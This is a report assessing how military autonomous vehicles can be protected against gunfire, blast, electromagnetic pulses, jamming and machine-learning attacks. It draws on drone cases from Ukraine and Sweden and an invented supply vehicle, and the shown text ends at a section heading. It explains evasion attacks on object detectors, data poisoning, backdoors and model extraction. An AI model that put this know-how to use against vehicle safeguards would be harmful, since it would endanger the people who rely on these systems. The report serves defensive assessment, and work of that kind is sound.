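# Protecting military autonomous vehicles against kinetic, electromagnetic and machine-learning attacks

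## The vehicle, its learned components and the terms of the assessment

A military autonomous vehicle is an uncrewed ground vehicle, aircraft or vessel that drives, flies or sails itself for at least part of a mission. Armed forces use them to carry supplies, evacuate casualties, clear routes, observe and strike. Opponents attack them in three main ways. Kinetic attacks damage the vehicle with bullets, fragments or blast. Electromagnetic attacks use radiated energy. An electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a short, intense burst from a nuclear or non-nuclear source, can upset or destroy electronics. A high-power microwave emitter does similar harm with a directed beam or burst, and a jammer drowns out signals the vehicle needs. Machine-learning attacks exploit the vehicle's learned components, the parts of its software whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as an object detector or a terrain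 classifier. These attacks can succeed without physically damaging the vehicle.

Engineers have standards for armour and electromagnetic hardening that specify a threat level, a test method and a passing result, but they mostly lack such standards for learned components. Comparing the defences therefore requires a common measure, called here the degree of protection, which combines the threat level a component has been shown to withstand with the quality of the evidence for it. A supplier's demonstration and an independent test against the same threat can support very different degrees of protection.

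### From sensor to motor

Engineers usually divide the software of an autonomous vehicle into stages. Sensors produce raw measurements, such as camera images, distances from lidar (which times the return of laser pulses), satellite-navigation fixes and accelerations. Perception turns these into objects and surfaces, such as a truck or soft ground. Localisation estimates where the vehicle itself is. Planning picks a path or manoeuvre, and control converts it into commands for motors, brakes or control surfaces. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) describes civilian drones with much the same structure, including a central flight controller and a radio link to a ground station.

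In *Towards data-driven autonomous cyber defence for military unmanned vehicles*, Kaasen, Grov and colleagues worked on Tor, a tracked THeMIS military ground vehicle from Milrem Robotics with a top speed of 20 km/h. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment had added sensors and autonomy software to it. One computer runs the sensor drivers and the autonomy software, and another runs Milrem's own code, which has low-level control over the actuators. A small program on the first computer passes drive commands to the second. The parts communicate by publishing messages that other parts subscribe to.

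This arrangement creates weaknesses that do not depend on the learned components. A subscriber treats a false message from a compromised part as genuine. The autonomy software also combines camera, lidar and satellite data by time of observation, so a skewed clock in one sensor could produce a wrong picture of the surroundings even if every sensor measures correctly.

As for which stages come from training, perception usually does, at least where cameras are involved, because nobody has managed to write down by hand what a truck looks like in all lights and from all sides. Localisation, planning and control are more often hand-written, though developers sometimes train parts of these too. The Swedish company Scaleout Systems has published an unusually clear example in Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), an account of a drone that it tested at −18 °C at Karlskoga. The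 learned part is a small object detector, YOLOv8 Nano, which draws a box around each object in the image and gives it a class and a confidence. Nearly everything after that is ordinary code:

- Position estimation computes range from the size of the box and the known size of the object, then averages over successive detections, with more weight on confident ones.
- A weighted formula scores the detected objects and puts the most valuable target first.
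- If the target drops out of view, the drone flies to its last known position and keeps searching.
- Once the camera picks the target up again, a PID controller, a standard feedback rule that corrects in proportion to the error, its accumulation and its rate of change, steers the drone towards it.

The detector takes about 30 milliseconds per image, according to its supplier, Scaleout. A drone at 20 m/s travels 0.6 m in that time. Scaleout also reports a range error of 0.5 to 5 per cent for a single frame and 1 to 2 metres after averaging.

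The detector's errors carry through to the hand-written stages. Range is calculated with the pinhole camera formula, in which distance equals focal length times true height, divided by height in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a vehicle 3 m high that measures 30 pixels in the image is 100 m away. If the detector labels it as a class of vehicle 2 m high, the formula gives 67 m. Averaging does little to correct this, because it removes jitter that changes from frame to frame but not a mistake that repeats in every frame. If the detector makes that mistake with high confidence, the weighting gives it more influence on the average.

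### How much autonomy vehicles have

Jamming explains much of the demand for autonomy, since a vehicle that needs no radio link can keep operating when links are jammed. The best-known result is the Russian V2U, a loitering munition (a small aircraft that searches for a target and destroys itself in the attack) that Russia first used in combat in February 2025. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) sets out what HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, reported from recovered examples. The evidence on the hardware is fairly firm: a camera, a downward-facing lidar, a 128-gigabyte drive, a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, and a Jetson Orin, a small computing module from the US company Nvidia that can run neural networks on board.

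Accounts of what the software does with this hardware are mostly inference. HUR suggested that the drone navigates by comparing camera footage with stored images, and stated that it searches for and selects targets by itself. The swarming claim rests on the account of Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who inspects the wrecks. He described seven V2Us forming a circle over a village in May 2025, recognising each other by the colours on their wings, and then diving at vehicles near a parcel depot and at people in a market. Long War Journal observes that if those were civilians and the software did pick them, the drone may be unable to tell some civilian targets from military ones, or its developers may have programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as targets.

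According to *Угроза будущего* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Телеграф, Beskrestnov later wrote, in September 2025, that he had come across a third V2U without a modem, and so without any communication channel. This is good evidence that no operator steered those aircraft, but weaker evidence that they recognised targets, because a drone with no receiver could also be flying to a fixed point.

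Better evidence came from another Russian drone, a Molniya that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian specialists read the unencrypted modules from this attack and from intact test drones. They found terrain images for navigation and code that listed the classes of object to attack. Operators had sent the drone towards a petrol station, and software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks picked the final aim point. The drone hit an apartment building on the way. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that Ukrainian experts found Jetson Orin modules in the wreckage of other Russian drones that had no remote-control antennas, and took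 the missing antennas as one sign that those drones had operated autonomously. Nvidia confirmed the identity of the modules in the photographs, but the analysis of the software comes only from the Ukrainian side.

In the Swedish case, by contrast, the supplier is cooperative but there is little independent observation. In January 2026 BAE Systems Bofors showed ALMA (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition), running Scaleout's software on board, at an event in Karlskoga. Nordic Defence Sector's *How the industrial giants will scale up* separately confirms that Bofors presented the concept that month. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano to independently pick*, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive, all in under 320 seconds. People had set the mission's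 limits and pressed the start button, and a pilot stood by without intervening.

TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* notes that BAE's release on the event doesn't mention the strike. It also reports a continuous connection throughout the test, whereas Tom's Hardware says the mission needed no communication. Both can be true if the link was available but the software didn't use it. In that case, the test showed less about operating under jamming than a flight with the radio off would have. It is also unclear how the ALMA flight relates to the one in Scaleout's February account, though Tom's Hardware treats them as separate demonstrations. Neither has led to a fielded weapon or a procurement order.

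Other trials in 2026 combine autonomy and human command in different proportions. Auterion (2026), a US drone-software company, announced that one operator had commanded three strike drones against three targets in a live-fire test in Florida. In England, soldiers from three countries programmed swarms that picked out targets in woodland, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026). Amy McAuliffe, a weapons-technology specialist, cautions that there are no reliable figures for AI-guided drones, but that they seem to be a small share of the millions of drones Russia and Ukraine have used. In many AI-guided drones, a person still picks the target and the software only flies the last stretch. She also doubts some Ukrainian claims of full autonomy, because reports describe the quadcopters involved as pre-programmed.

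The exact share matters less for protection than it might seem, because a drone that flies only its last 500 metres on a learned component depends on that component over that distance as completely as a V2U does.

### How training works, and why chosen inputs defeat it

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. An image goes in as a list of pixel values. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative sums with zero, and passes the results on. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer. YOLOv8 Nano has roughly three million weights. Its developer, Ultralytics, gives the file size as about 10.7 megabytes.

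Training sets the weights. People label a large collection of images, and the network starts with weights that give useless answers. For each batch of images a training program computes the loss $L$, a number that is large when the scores disagree with the labels. It then works out in which direction each weight would have to move to reduce the loss, and moves it a little way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

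where $\eta$ is the size of the step. After many thousands of such steps the scores mostly agree with the labels. Engineers then test the network on labelled images that they kept out of training. If it gets 95 in 100 right, they expect something similar in use, as long as the images in use resemble the collection.

Learned components often perform worse in the field than in tests, even without an opponent. Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, says in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* that a model trained in the desert won't work well in a city. An opponent can also deliberately seek out inputs that cause errors. The test score is an average over images that nobody chose for that purpose, so it is a poor guide to worst-case performance.

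The size of the difference shows up even in a toy model that has only one layer and adds up its inputs:

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Suppose a detector computes a score $s$ as a weighted sum of an image's $n$ pixel values and reports an obstacle when $s$ exceeds a threshold. Every weight has the same size $w$, but some are negative, and each pixel value may change by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. Sensor noise pushes pixel values up and down at random, so its effects largely cancel and the score typically moves by about $\varepsilon w\sqrt{n}$. If every change instead lowers the score, the score falls by $\varepsilon w n$, which is $\sqrt{n}$ times as far. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has about 1.23 million values, so the worst change moves the score about 1,100 times as far as noise of the same size. A network can therefore perform well under ordinary noise in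 testing and still have this weakness.

Real networks aren't simple sums, but many behave nearly like one over small changes to the input. Researchers still disagree about how much of the effect this explains. A network can also rely on textures or colours that happened to go with the label in its training images and that a person would never use. An opponent can exploit either property in an evasion attack, which uses an input or physical object designed to make a trained model give a wrong output. The arithmetic above assumes control over every pixel, which someone standing beside a road doesn't have, so experiments are needed to show how well evasion works outdoors, at a distance and in changing light.

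Tom's Hardware reports that defenders in Zaporizhzhia have already tried to confuse image recognition by propping plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks. It gives no figure for how often this works.

### Susceptibility, vulnerability and recoverability

Survivability is the ability to avoid, withstand and recover from attack while still doing the mission. Assessors break it into parts. Susceptibility is how likely a threat is to engage the vehicle successfully. Vulnerability is how badly the vehicle suffers once that has happened. Recoverability is how well and how quickly it regains its function afterwards. If each is written as a probability, the chance of losing the mission to one attack is roughly

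$$P_{\text{loss}} = S \times V \times (1 - R)$$

with $S$ the chance of a successful engagement, $V$ the chance that the engagement stops the mission, and $R$ the chance of recovering in time. With made-up values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.25 the result is 0.15.

"Susceptibility" and "vulnerability" have different meanings in related disciplines. Electromagnetic-compatibility engineers use "susceptibility" for a device's tendency to malfunction in an electromagnetic field, which is closer to what this report calls vulnerability. In software security, a "vulnerability" is a particular flaw. Anyone comparing test reports from different departments has to convert between these meanings.

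The terms are easy to apply to a bullet. Susceptibility depends on whether a shooter can see, aim at and hit the vehicle. Vulnerability depends on whether the round gets through the plate and on what lies behind it. Recoverability depends on whether the vehicle can keep moving despite damage or be repaired. With an electromagnetic pulse, the engagement succeeds when a field of the stated strength reaches the hull. Shielding and circuit design then determine how much harm it does. A computer that resets may be working again in a minute, while one with burnt-out circuits needs replacing.

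A deceptive image engages the vehicle when it enters the camera's view at a distance and angle where it can have an effect. Vulnerability covers whether the model then gives a wrong output and what the rest of the vehicle does with that output. In these terms, the model's robustness is equivalent to armour plate, and a planner that checks the detector against lidar is equivalent to a second bulkhead. Recovery can be instant, because the detector may be right again as soon as the object leaves the frame, but it can be impossible if the vehicle has already driven into a ditch.

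Recoverability gets the least attention of the three, and the Norwegian tests show why it deserves more. Kaasen and colleagues assumed that an opponent already controlled one part inside Tor and tested what the opponent could do with it. When that part flooded the network, the operator lost telemetry and the video froze. Both came back once the flooding ended, although the experiments also had side effects that required a restart. A false emergency stop halted the vehicle at once, and it stayed halted until someone sent a specific command. Interference with the generator made it shut down and restart repeatedly, and the team stopped the test before it damaged anything.

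An operator with a working radio can send that specific command. Madsen, Grov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles* that there may be no such operator on a covert mission or beyond network coverage. A brief upset can then make the whole mission fail.

### An invented supply vehicle

From here on, the assessment uses an invented vehicle, because the steps are easier to follow with a concrete example. The vehicle resembles real ones such as the THeMIS. According to Madsen and colleagues, Milrem delivered fourteen THeMIS vehicles to Ukraine in 2022 and 2023, half for casualty evacuation and half for route clearance. All the figures for the invented vehicle are assumptions.

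The supply vehicle is an uncrewed, tracked, diesel-electric machine. It carries 500 kg of ammunition, water and medical stores over 12 km of tracks and broken ground to a unit that needs them within 90 minutes. At an average of 12 km/h the trip takes an hour, which leaves 30 minutes to recover from any problems. On the civilian scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5, the vehicle is level 4, meaning that it does all the driving under certain conditions, here on surveyed routes. An operator can override it while the radio works.

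A learned terrain classifier uses camera images to label the ground ahead as firm, soft, water or vegetation. A learned obstacle detector uses camera and thermal images to mark people, vehicles and rocks. A hand-written routine measures the height of objects above the ground from lidar returns. The vehicle combines satellite navigation, track rotation and inertial sensor data to determine its position. The planner, also hand-written, routes the vehicle over firm ground where possible, steers it around obstacles and stops it if anything blocks the way.

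An attack surface is all the points at which an adversary can affect the vehicle. For learned components, it includes stages well before the mission, such as training. In data poisoning, an adversary tampers with the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in the model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In model extraction, an adversary recovers the model, or a working copy, by querying it or by seizing the machine that runs it.

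Field updates widen this attack surface. Scaleout describes ground stations that train on their own battalion's data and share only the resulting model changes. Ultralytics says the same system guides non-specialists in the field through labelling the images. Training in the field keeps the model current with the terrain, but it also lets many more people and machines alter the model that every vehicle runs.

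| Component | Attack class | Consequence for the supply vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Hull, tracks, drive motors | Kinetic | Vehicle immobile, cargo lost |
| Generator and battery | Kinetic; electromagnetic, through their control electronics | Loss of power, perhaps repeated restarts |
| Computers and wiring | Electromagnetic (pulse, microwave); kinetic | Reset or permanent failure; vehicle stops where it is |
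| Cameras | Kinetic; machine learning (evasion) | No image, or an image that misleads both learned components |
| Thermal camera | Kinetic; machine learning (evasion) | Missed people and engines, above all at night |
| Lidar | Kinetic; electromagnetic (false or swamped laser returns) | Missing or phantom obstacles; loss of the main check on the cameras |
| Satellite-navigation receiver | Electromagnetic (jamming, false signals, pulse through the antenna) | Position drifts; vehicle leaves the surveyed route |
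| Radio | Electromagnetic (jamming, pulse through the antenna) | Operator loses video and the ability to override |
| Terrain classifier | Machine learning (evasion, poisoning, backdoor) | Soft ground or water passes as firm; vehicle bogs down |
| Obstacle detector | Machine learning (evasion, poisoning, backdoor) | Collision, or a stop for something that isn't there |
| Training data and labels | Machine learning (poisoning) | The same fault in every vehicle that receives the model |
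| Model files and updates | Machine learning (backdoor, extraction) | Altered behaviour; opponent can prepare evasion attacks on a copy |
| Internal message network | Software intrusion through a compromised part | False brake, stop or generator commands |

The internal network fits none of the three classes. It is in the table because a compromised part can halt the vehicle just as a bullet or a deceptive image can, and someone inspecting the stopped vehicle may not be able to tell which was the cause. In several rows, the consequence is that the vehicle stops. Stopping is the safe response on a civilian road, but on a supply route it makes the vehicle a stationary target for the opponent. Any stop of more than 30 minutes also fails the mission, even if nobody fires at the vehicle.

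Bates and Akram (2020), in *Driverless Vehicle Security for Military Applications*, reached a similar point by considering what an enemy would want to achieve against a driverless supply vehicle in a desert war zone. One of the few attacks they rated high was a person walking in front of the vehicle so that it stops and the enemy can capture it. This attack needs no emitter or deceptive pattern, and the obstacle detector works as its designers intended. Bates and Akram considered software that doesn't stop for people in certain zones, or that stops only for signs of surrender, and saw problems with both.

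## Assessing protection against kinetic attack

A bullet, a shell burst and a mine can each stop the supply vehicle in a different way, so a measure against one may be useless against another. DoD's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), a US test manual, lists the damage mechanisms as penetration by projectiles or fragments, shock, blast and fire.

A penetrating hit concentrates its energy on a small area, so the damage depends mostly on what lies behind the hole. A rifle bullet will stop the vehicle if it goes through a motor controller but does little harm if it goes through a crate of water. Many small attack drones carry a shaped charge, which forms a thin, very fast jet of metal that penetrates far thicker steel than a bullet can. Fragments from a shell or grenade are irregular and lose speed quickly, so modest plate stops most of them. But they are numerous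 and hit parts outside the plate, such as lenses, antennas and cables.

Blast is the pressure wave from an explosion. It weakens fast with distance, but an explosion under the hull can break a track or overturn a light vehicle. Shock is the jolt that travels through the structure. It can crack solder joints or unseat connectors far from the impact, even when the impact leaves no hole. Autonomy adds a weakness because the software depends on precise sensor alignment. If shock turns the camera by one degree relative to the lidar, an object 20 m away appears about 35 cm out of place. Fire acts more slowly, but with fuel, batteries and up to 500 kg of ammunition on board, it can destroy a vehicle that the original hit barely damaged.

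### The survival formula

For kinetic attack, assessors usually leave recovery out of the mission-loss formula and state the chance of survival:

$$P_{\text{survive}} = 1 - P_{\text{hit}} \times P_{\text{kill}\mid\text{hit}}$$

$P_{\text{hit}}$ stands for susceptibility, and $P_{\text{kill}\mid\text{hit}}$, the chance that a hit kills the vehicle, stands for vulnerability. If these are 0.3 and 0.5, the vehicle survives one engagement with probability 0.85 and five independent engagements with probability 0.85⁵, or about 0.44. If better protection halves vulnerability to 0.25, survival rises to 0.925 for one engagement and about 0.68 for five. Halving susceptibility instead would give the same figures, so a designer can compare camouflage and armour on one scale.

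The result depends heavily on what counts as a kill. If the assessor counts only total losses, a supply vehicle with a broken track and an intact hull has survived, but it has failed its mission if nobody can fix the track within the 30 minutes it has to spare. The figure of 0.44 is also probably too high, because it depends on the engagements being independent. A vehicle immobilised by a first hit is much easier to hit again. If $P_{\text{hit}}$ rises to 0.9 once it stops, its chance of surviving each later engagement drops from 0.85 to 0.55.

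Concealment lowers the first factor. A vehicle is harder to find if it is low, quiet and cool, travels at night and varies its route. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) describes ground robots as far harder to spot than trucks or cars. But concealment has become less reliable as sensors have multiplied. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes how drones, space-based communications and dispersed electronic and acoustic sensors have made surprise difficult.

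Active protection also reduces hits, by destroying or diverting the incoming weapon. A Ukrainian commander told Rozouvan (2026), in *DDAC 2026*, that a ground robot carrying a counter-drone system could be a "game changer". Cost is a problem for small vehicles. In RBC-Ukraine's *Steel instead of soldiers* (2026), an officer with the callsign Witcher, who runs a robot company in Ukraine's 32nd Mechanized Brigade, praises an AI-guided module that shoots down first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target using an on-board camera. He says the module costs up to 1.5 million, presumably in hryvnias, and reckons that it pays for itself after five kills. An ordinary ground robot costs about 300,000 hryvnias, or some $7,000, according to League of Ukrainian Canadians' *Are Robots Replacing Soldiers in Ukraine War?* The module can therefore cost as much as five robots, and Witcher's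 estimate holds if each drone it shoots down would otherwise have destroyed one.

Armour lowers the second factor but adds weight. Steel 6 mm thick weighs about 47 kg per square metre, so covering 10 square metres of the supply vehicle would add 470 kg, nearly the weight of its whole cargo. A 1.5-square-metre box of the same steel around the computers and motor controllers would add about 70 kg. It could also help with electromagnetic shielding if its builders seal the openings properly.

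Duplicating components and placing them apart adds less weight than armour. Suppose a hit has a 0.3 chance of disabling a given computer. A second computer beside the first adds little protection, because the same spray of fragments would probably reach both. If the second computer is at the other end of the hull, with its own power and cables, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both falls to 0.09. Designers easily forget to separate the cables, but two computers that share one cable duct have a single point of failure.

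### Writing the requirement and testing it

A requirement such as "resistant to small-arms fire" can be tested only if it specifies the ammunition, the distance and what counts as resistance. STANAG 4569, the NATO agreement on armour protection, specifies all three, so that a commander can choose equipment for a given threat and a country can upgrade its vehicles to match one. The catalogue entry for NATO's *Protection Levels for Occupants of Logistic and Light Armoured Vehicles* (2012) lists issues from 2004, 2012 and 2014, followed by a restricted issue of 15 February 2022. The 2022 issue is tied to Edition D of the test procedures, AEP-55, and to two companion publications, AVPP-01 and AVPP-02. The publicly available level tables come from older editions, so anyone writing a contract should get the current text through a national authority.

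In those open tables, Level 1 means protection against three kinds of rifle round fired from 30 m, including 7.62 mm ball ammunition at 833 m/s. It also covers a 20 mm steel fragment simulator at 520 m/s, which represents a fragment of a 155 mm artillery shell. The next levels add armour-piercing rifle ammunition, Level 4 adds fire from a 14.5 mm heavy machine gun at 200 m, and the highest levels add automatic cannon fire. Mines have a separate scale, which runs from grenades and small anti-personnel devices at Level 1 to 10 kg of explosive under the vehicle at Level 4. A vehicle can therefore have a high level against bullets and a low one against mines, so a brochure that quotes a single number is incomplete.

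The older second edition, NATO's *Protection Levels for Occupants of Armoured Vehicles*, has annexes for kinetic projectiles and for grenades and blast mines, but lists the test volumes for improvised explosive devices and chemical energy threats, which include shaped charges, as still in preparation. This gap matters a great deal in Ukraine. According to Military Vehicles Data's *STANAG 4569*, a less authoritative source, AEP-55 now has four volumes that extend to both threats. Even so, a Level 1 certificate for bullets and fragments is no evidence that the roof will stop a drone with a shaped charge.

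The first volume of AEP-55, NATO's *Procedures for Evaluating the Protection Level of Logistic and Light Armoured Vehicles* (2011), sets out reproducible tests for qualifying and accepting a vehicle against projectiles and artillery fragments. In such ballistic tests, the laboratory fires a standard projectile at a measured speed into the armour, including weak points such as joints and hatches. A thin metal sheet hangs behind the armour, and a hole in it counts as a failure. For mines, the laboratory seats instrumented dummies in the vehicle and compares the loads on their legs and spines with injury limits. The Dutch research organisation TNO offers independent testing for every protection level and helps to develop the standards (*STANAG 4569 Test Certification*).

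A vehicle can fail under fire even if its plates have passed their own tests, and US live fire testing exists to reveal such failures. Congress wrote it into the United States Code's *Title 10* in 1986. Before a covered system can go beyond low-rate initial production, testers must fire at it with munitions it is likely to face in combat. The system must be "configured for combat", which means carrying all the fuel, explosives and other dangerous materials it normally would. The tests must come early enough for engineers to correct any faults found.

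Testers start with small parts and work up to complete vehicles, since they can shoot at a hundred plates for the price of one vehicle. On the supply vehicle, they would begin with samples of armour and lens covers. Next they would fire at the computer box with the computers running, to see whether shock resets them. They might then cut a cable or drain a coolant circuit in a complete vehicle and watch how the software responds, which needs no ammunition. They would fire at a loaded, fuelled vehicle only at the end. That shot can reveal what the earlier steps miss, such as a fragment that starts a cargo fire, which then burns through the cable to the second computer. Afterwards, repair crews work under time pressure, and engineers retest their fixes.

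The Secretary of Defense can waive the legal requirement to test a complete vehicle as unreasonably expensive and impractical, and instead accept live fire tests of components, combined with modelling and combat data. In wartime the President can suspend the requirement altogether. An assessor who sees "live fire tested" in a file should therefore check whether the test covered the complete vehicle or only components.

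### With nobody on board

Both procedures focus on protecting people. The NATO levels describe protection for "occupants", and the US law puts its primary emphasis on casualties among users. The United States Code requires live fire testing for major systems with features meant to protect their users in combat. A cheap uncrewed vehicle will usually meet neither condition, so the testing is compulsory for it only if the Secretary designates it.

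Without a crew, the dummies, protected compartment and blast-absorbing seat are unnecessary, and the test needs a different passing result. One possible replacement comes from a statutory note in the United States Code, which defines a broader kind of survivability testing by an attack's effects on communications, firepower, mobility and catastrophic survivability. A requirement for the supply vehicle might be that, within 30 minutes of a 20 mm fragment simulator striking any exposed point at 520 m/s, the vehicle is moving along its route again with at least one camera and the lidar working. Like the NATO levels, this requirement specifies a threat and a passing result, but the result is a working vehicle instead of an uninjured soldier.

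Assessments of robots that evacuate casualties should still apply the human injury limits, because a wounded soldier on board is an occupant even if the robot has no driver.

The critical parts also differ from those of a crewed vehicle. In an armoured truck, the driver sits behind the thickest plate and can look out of another window if one breaks. The supply vehicle's cameras have to be outside the armour or behind something transparent, and both learned components depend on them. A fragment too weak to damage the hull can disable the obstacle detector. A fragment that only cracks the lens cover is worse, because the camera keeps sending images, but they are unlike anything in the training set and the detector may misread them without reporting a fault. Sensible measures are cheap: spare cameras on different sides, covers that crews can replace in the field, and a check that compares images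 from overlapping cameras.

An army can also send more vehicles instead of adding armour. In the example above, one vehicle had a 0.44 chance of surviving five engagements, or 0.68 with armour that halved its vulnerability. If two vehicles without the added armour survive or fail independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.56², or about 0.69. A second vehicle therefore improves the chance of getting at least one through by about as much as the armour does, and two vehicles deliver more cargo on average.

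Those fates are often not independent. Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines without any soldiers, and Russian drones defeated the assault (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines*). Axe thinks the defeat won't matter much, since Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands and the next 28 might succeed. They might, if the defenders run short of drones or are distracted. But if the defence can deal with 28 robots as easily as with one, sending more mostly adds to the losses. Larger numbers help even less if every vehicle runs a learned component with the same fault.

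### What the losses show

Ukraine and Russia now use enough ground robots to provide real data. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports 31,398 Ukrainian missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, and explains that drones have effectively stopped ordinary vehicles from making supply runs near the front. The zone where this happens has grown to as much as 15 to 20 km deep, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, so the supply vehicle's 12 km route could lie entirely inside it.

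The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) counts the Russian uncrewed ground vehicles that Ukrainian drones struck. The monthly figure fell from 460 in January to 215 in March, then rose to 511 in August. By late November the claimed total for the year had passed 4,000, but *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) notes that the Ukrainian General Staff's own tally since 2022 was only 3,213. A one-year total should not exceed the total for the whole war, so perhaps one count includes damaged robots and the other only destroyed ones, or some robots were counted twice. Neither count shows how vulnerable the robots are, because nobody outside Russia knows how many it sent. The rise over the summer could simply mean that Russia was using more robots.

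The Ukrainian mission counts have the opposite defect because they leave out failures. Units log successful missions, which earn them points they can spend on equipment.

By May 2026, Witcher's company had completed more than 500 missions, delivered over 130 tonnes and lost 38 robots, or about one robot for every 13 completed missions. These figures come from one commander in one sector, and his company had existed for little more than half a year. Conditions elsewhere can be much worse. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes the rescue of a soldier trapped for 33 days near Russian positions. Six robots were lost to the enemy or the terrain before a seventh covered 64 km and brought him back.

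Not all of these losses belong in the survival formula. Bidochko lists broken communications and difficult ground among the causes, along with mines, FPV drones and small arms. A commander quoted in Euromaidan Press' *"Future of war" meets Ukraine's black soil* blames mud-clogged wheels and failing electronics for many robots' poor performance in their first battle. Armour doesn't help a vehicle cross mud, and its weight makes crossing harder.

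At $7,000 each, 38 robots cost about $266,000, or some $530 per completed mission. Hardening that halved the loss rate would pay for itself only if it cost less than the robot and didn't reduce the robot's cargo. For these robots the limit is $7,000, which doesn't buy much certified armour or even a good lidar. If the supply vehicle, with its thermal cameras and computers, cost $200,000, the limit would be $200,000. Autonomy therefore weakens the case for treating vehicles as expendable, at least until the sensors it needs get much cheaper.

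Witcher counts 38 lost robots as 38 lives saved, but nobody can know how many soldiers would have died on the same trips, and a disabled robot can itself put people in danger. Russian crews have landed drones beside stuck robots to attack whoever comes to fetch them. Witcher and two others once went out to two robots that had stopped on their way to a wounded soldier, one with wire tangled in a cracked track and the other with an electronic fault. The men removed the cameras and a satellite terminal, missed their transport, sat under rocket fire and walked 15 km back through drone-covered country, helping the wounded man along. An army that treats its robots as expendable has to be willing to leave them where they stop, and the opponent may then get the computer and the model on it.

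Repair raises similar difficulties. Witcher's mechanics reuse so many parts that one satellite terminal can outlast three robots. Kirichenko writes that an armed robot that reportedly held a position for 45 days came in for maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. This reuse and maintenance both depend on a workshop close behind a front that hardly moves. As the article in War on the Rocks points out, an expeditionary force has to bring its spares, repair teams and communications with it.

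### How far "well established" goes

Compared with machine-learning defences, kinetic protection is well established for armoured, crewed vehicles. The threat levels are explicit, independent laboratories can repeat the tests, and live fire testing checks the complete vehicle. The method also works for uncrewed vehicles if assessors define a pass in terms of the vehicle's function.

The protection itself often doesn't carry over. Ukraine contracted more than 22,000 ground robots in the first part of 2026, and Censor.NET's *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026) describes regular tests by Brave1, the state's defence-technology cluster, in near-combat conditions. The tests help developers find weaknesses, but the description mentions no threat level that a robot must withstand. Witcher's crews then cut up the chassis, raise it and weld on their own protection,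 and nobody knows what that plate would stop until it is hit.

Units also track measures such as the return rate of robots, the share of missions completed and the time needed for repairs, according to Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine’s ‘Future Force’ Interview Series*. These figures are more realistic than test-range results because the opponent chooses the attack. However, they go out of date when the opponent changes weapons, and good results may come from a quiet sector rather than a good design.

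Armour is even less relevant to small attack drones, because any added plate reduces their range or payload. An assessor also learns little from how many were lost, because a loitering munition destroys itself when it succeeds. The useful measure is the share that reach a valid target, which depends on jamming, weather and software at least as much as on gunfire.

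## Assessing protection against electromagnetic pulse, microwaves and jamming

Electromagnetic attacks can stop the supply vehicle without visible damage. Some burn out or disrupt its electronics, while others interfere only with the signals they receive. An assessor has to consider the two separately, because a metal box that shields a computer from a pulse does not prevent a jammer from drowning out a satellite-navigation signal.

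### Damage, upset, denial and deception

The largest pulses come from nuclear weapons that explode above the atmosphere. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules, and the electrons radiate the pulse as the Earth's magnetic field bends their paths. The field rises within a few billionths of a second, and test laboratories use a waveform that peaks at 50,000 volts per metre (50 kV/m). Everything in sight of the explosion receives some of the pulse, which for an explosion at 100 km means a circle about 1,100 km in radius. Slower parts of the pulse follow, but they mainly drive currents in long power lines, so they threaten the supply vehicle only while it is plugged into the mains at its depot.

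Such an attack is very unlikely on any one mission, but it would hit every vehicle in the region at once. Sending two vehicles instead of one, which helped against gunfire, gives no protection if both have the same weakness.

A high-power microwave weapon has a much shorter reach, but an opponent can fire it repeatedly. In the Scientific American opinion article *The Emerging Artificial Intelligence Era Faces a Growing Threat*, David Stoudt, a directed-energy adviser at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, describes pulses that typically last less than a millionth of a second, with effective radiated powers from a million to a trillion watts. A weak pulse may flip a few bits in a processor, which then freezes or resets. If the computer freezes, a ground vehicle stops, but a drone falls. A stronger pulse can destroy structures inside the chip. Stoudt points out that the effects of these pulses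 often outlast the pulse itself, unlike those of jamming.

Jammers need far less power than pulse or microwave weapons because they only have to overpower a faint signal. A satellite-navigation signal reaches the ground at roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts. The operator's radio signal is much stronger, so a jammer has to be closer or more powerful to block it. A spoofer sends imitation satellite signals that make the receiver give a false position without warning. Jamming is easier to handle than spoofing because the receiver reports that it has lost the signal, and the vehicle can switch to other sensors.

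### Front doors and back doors

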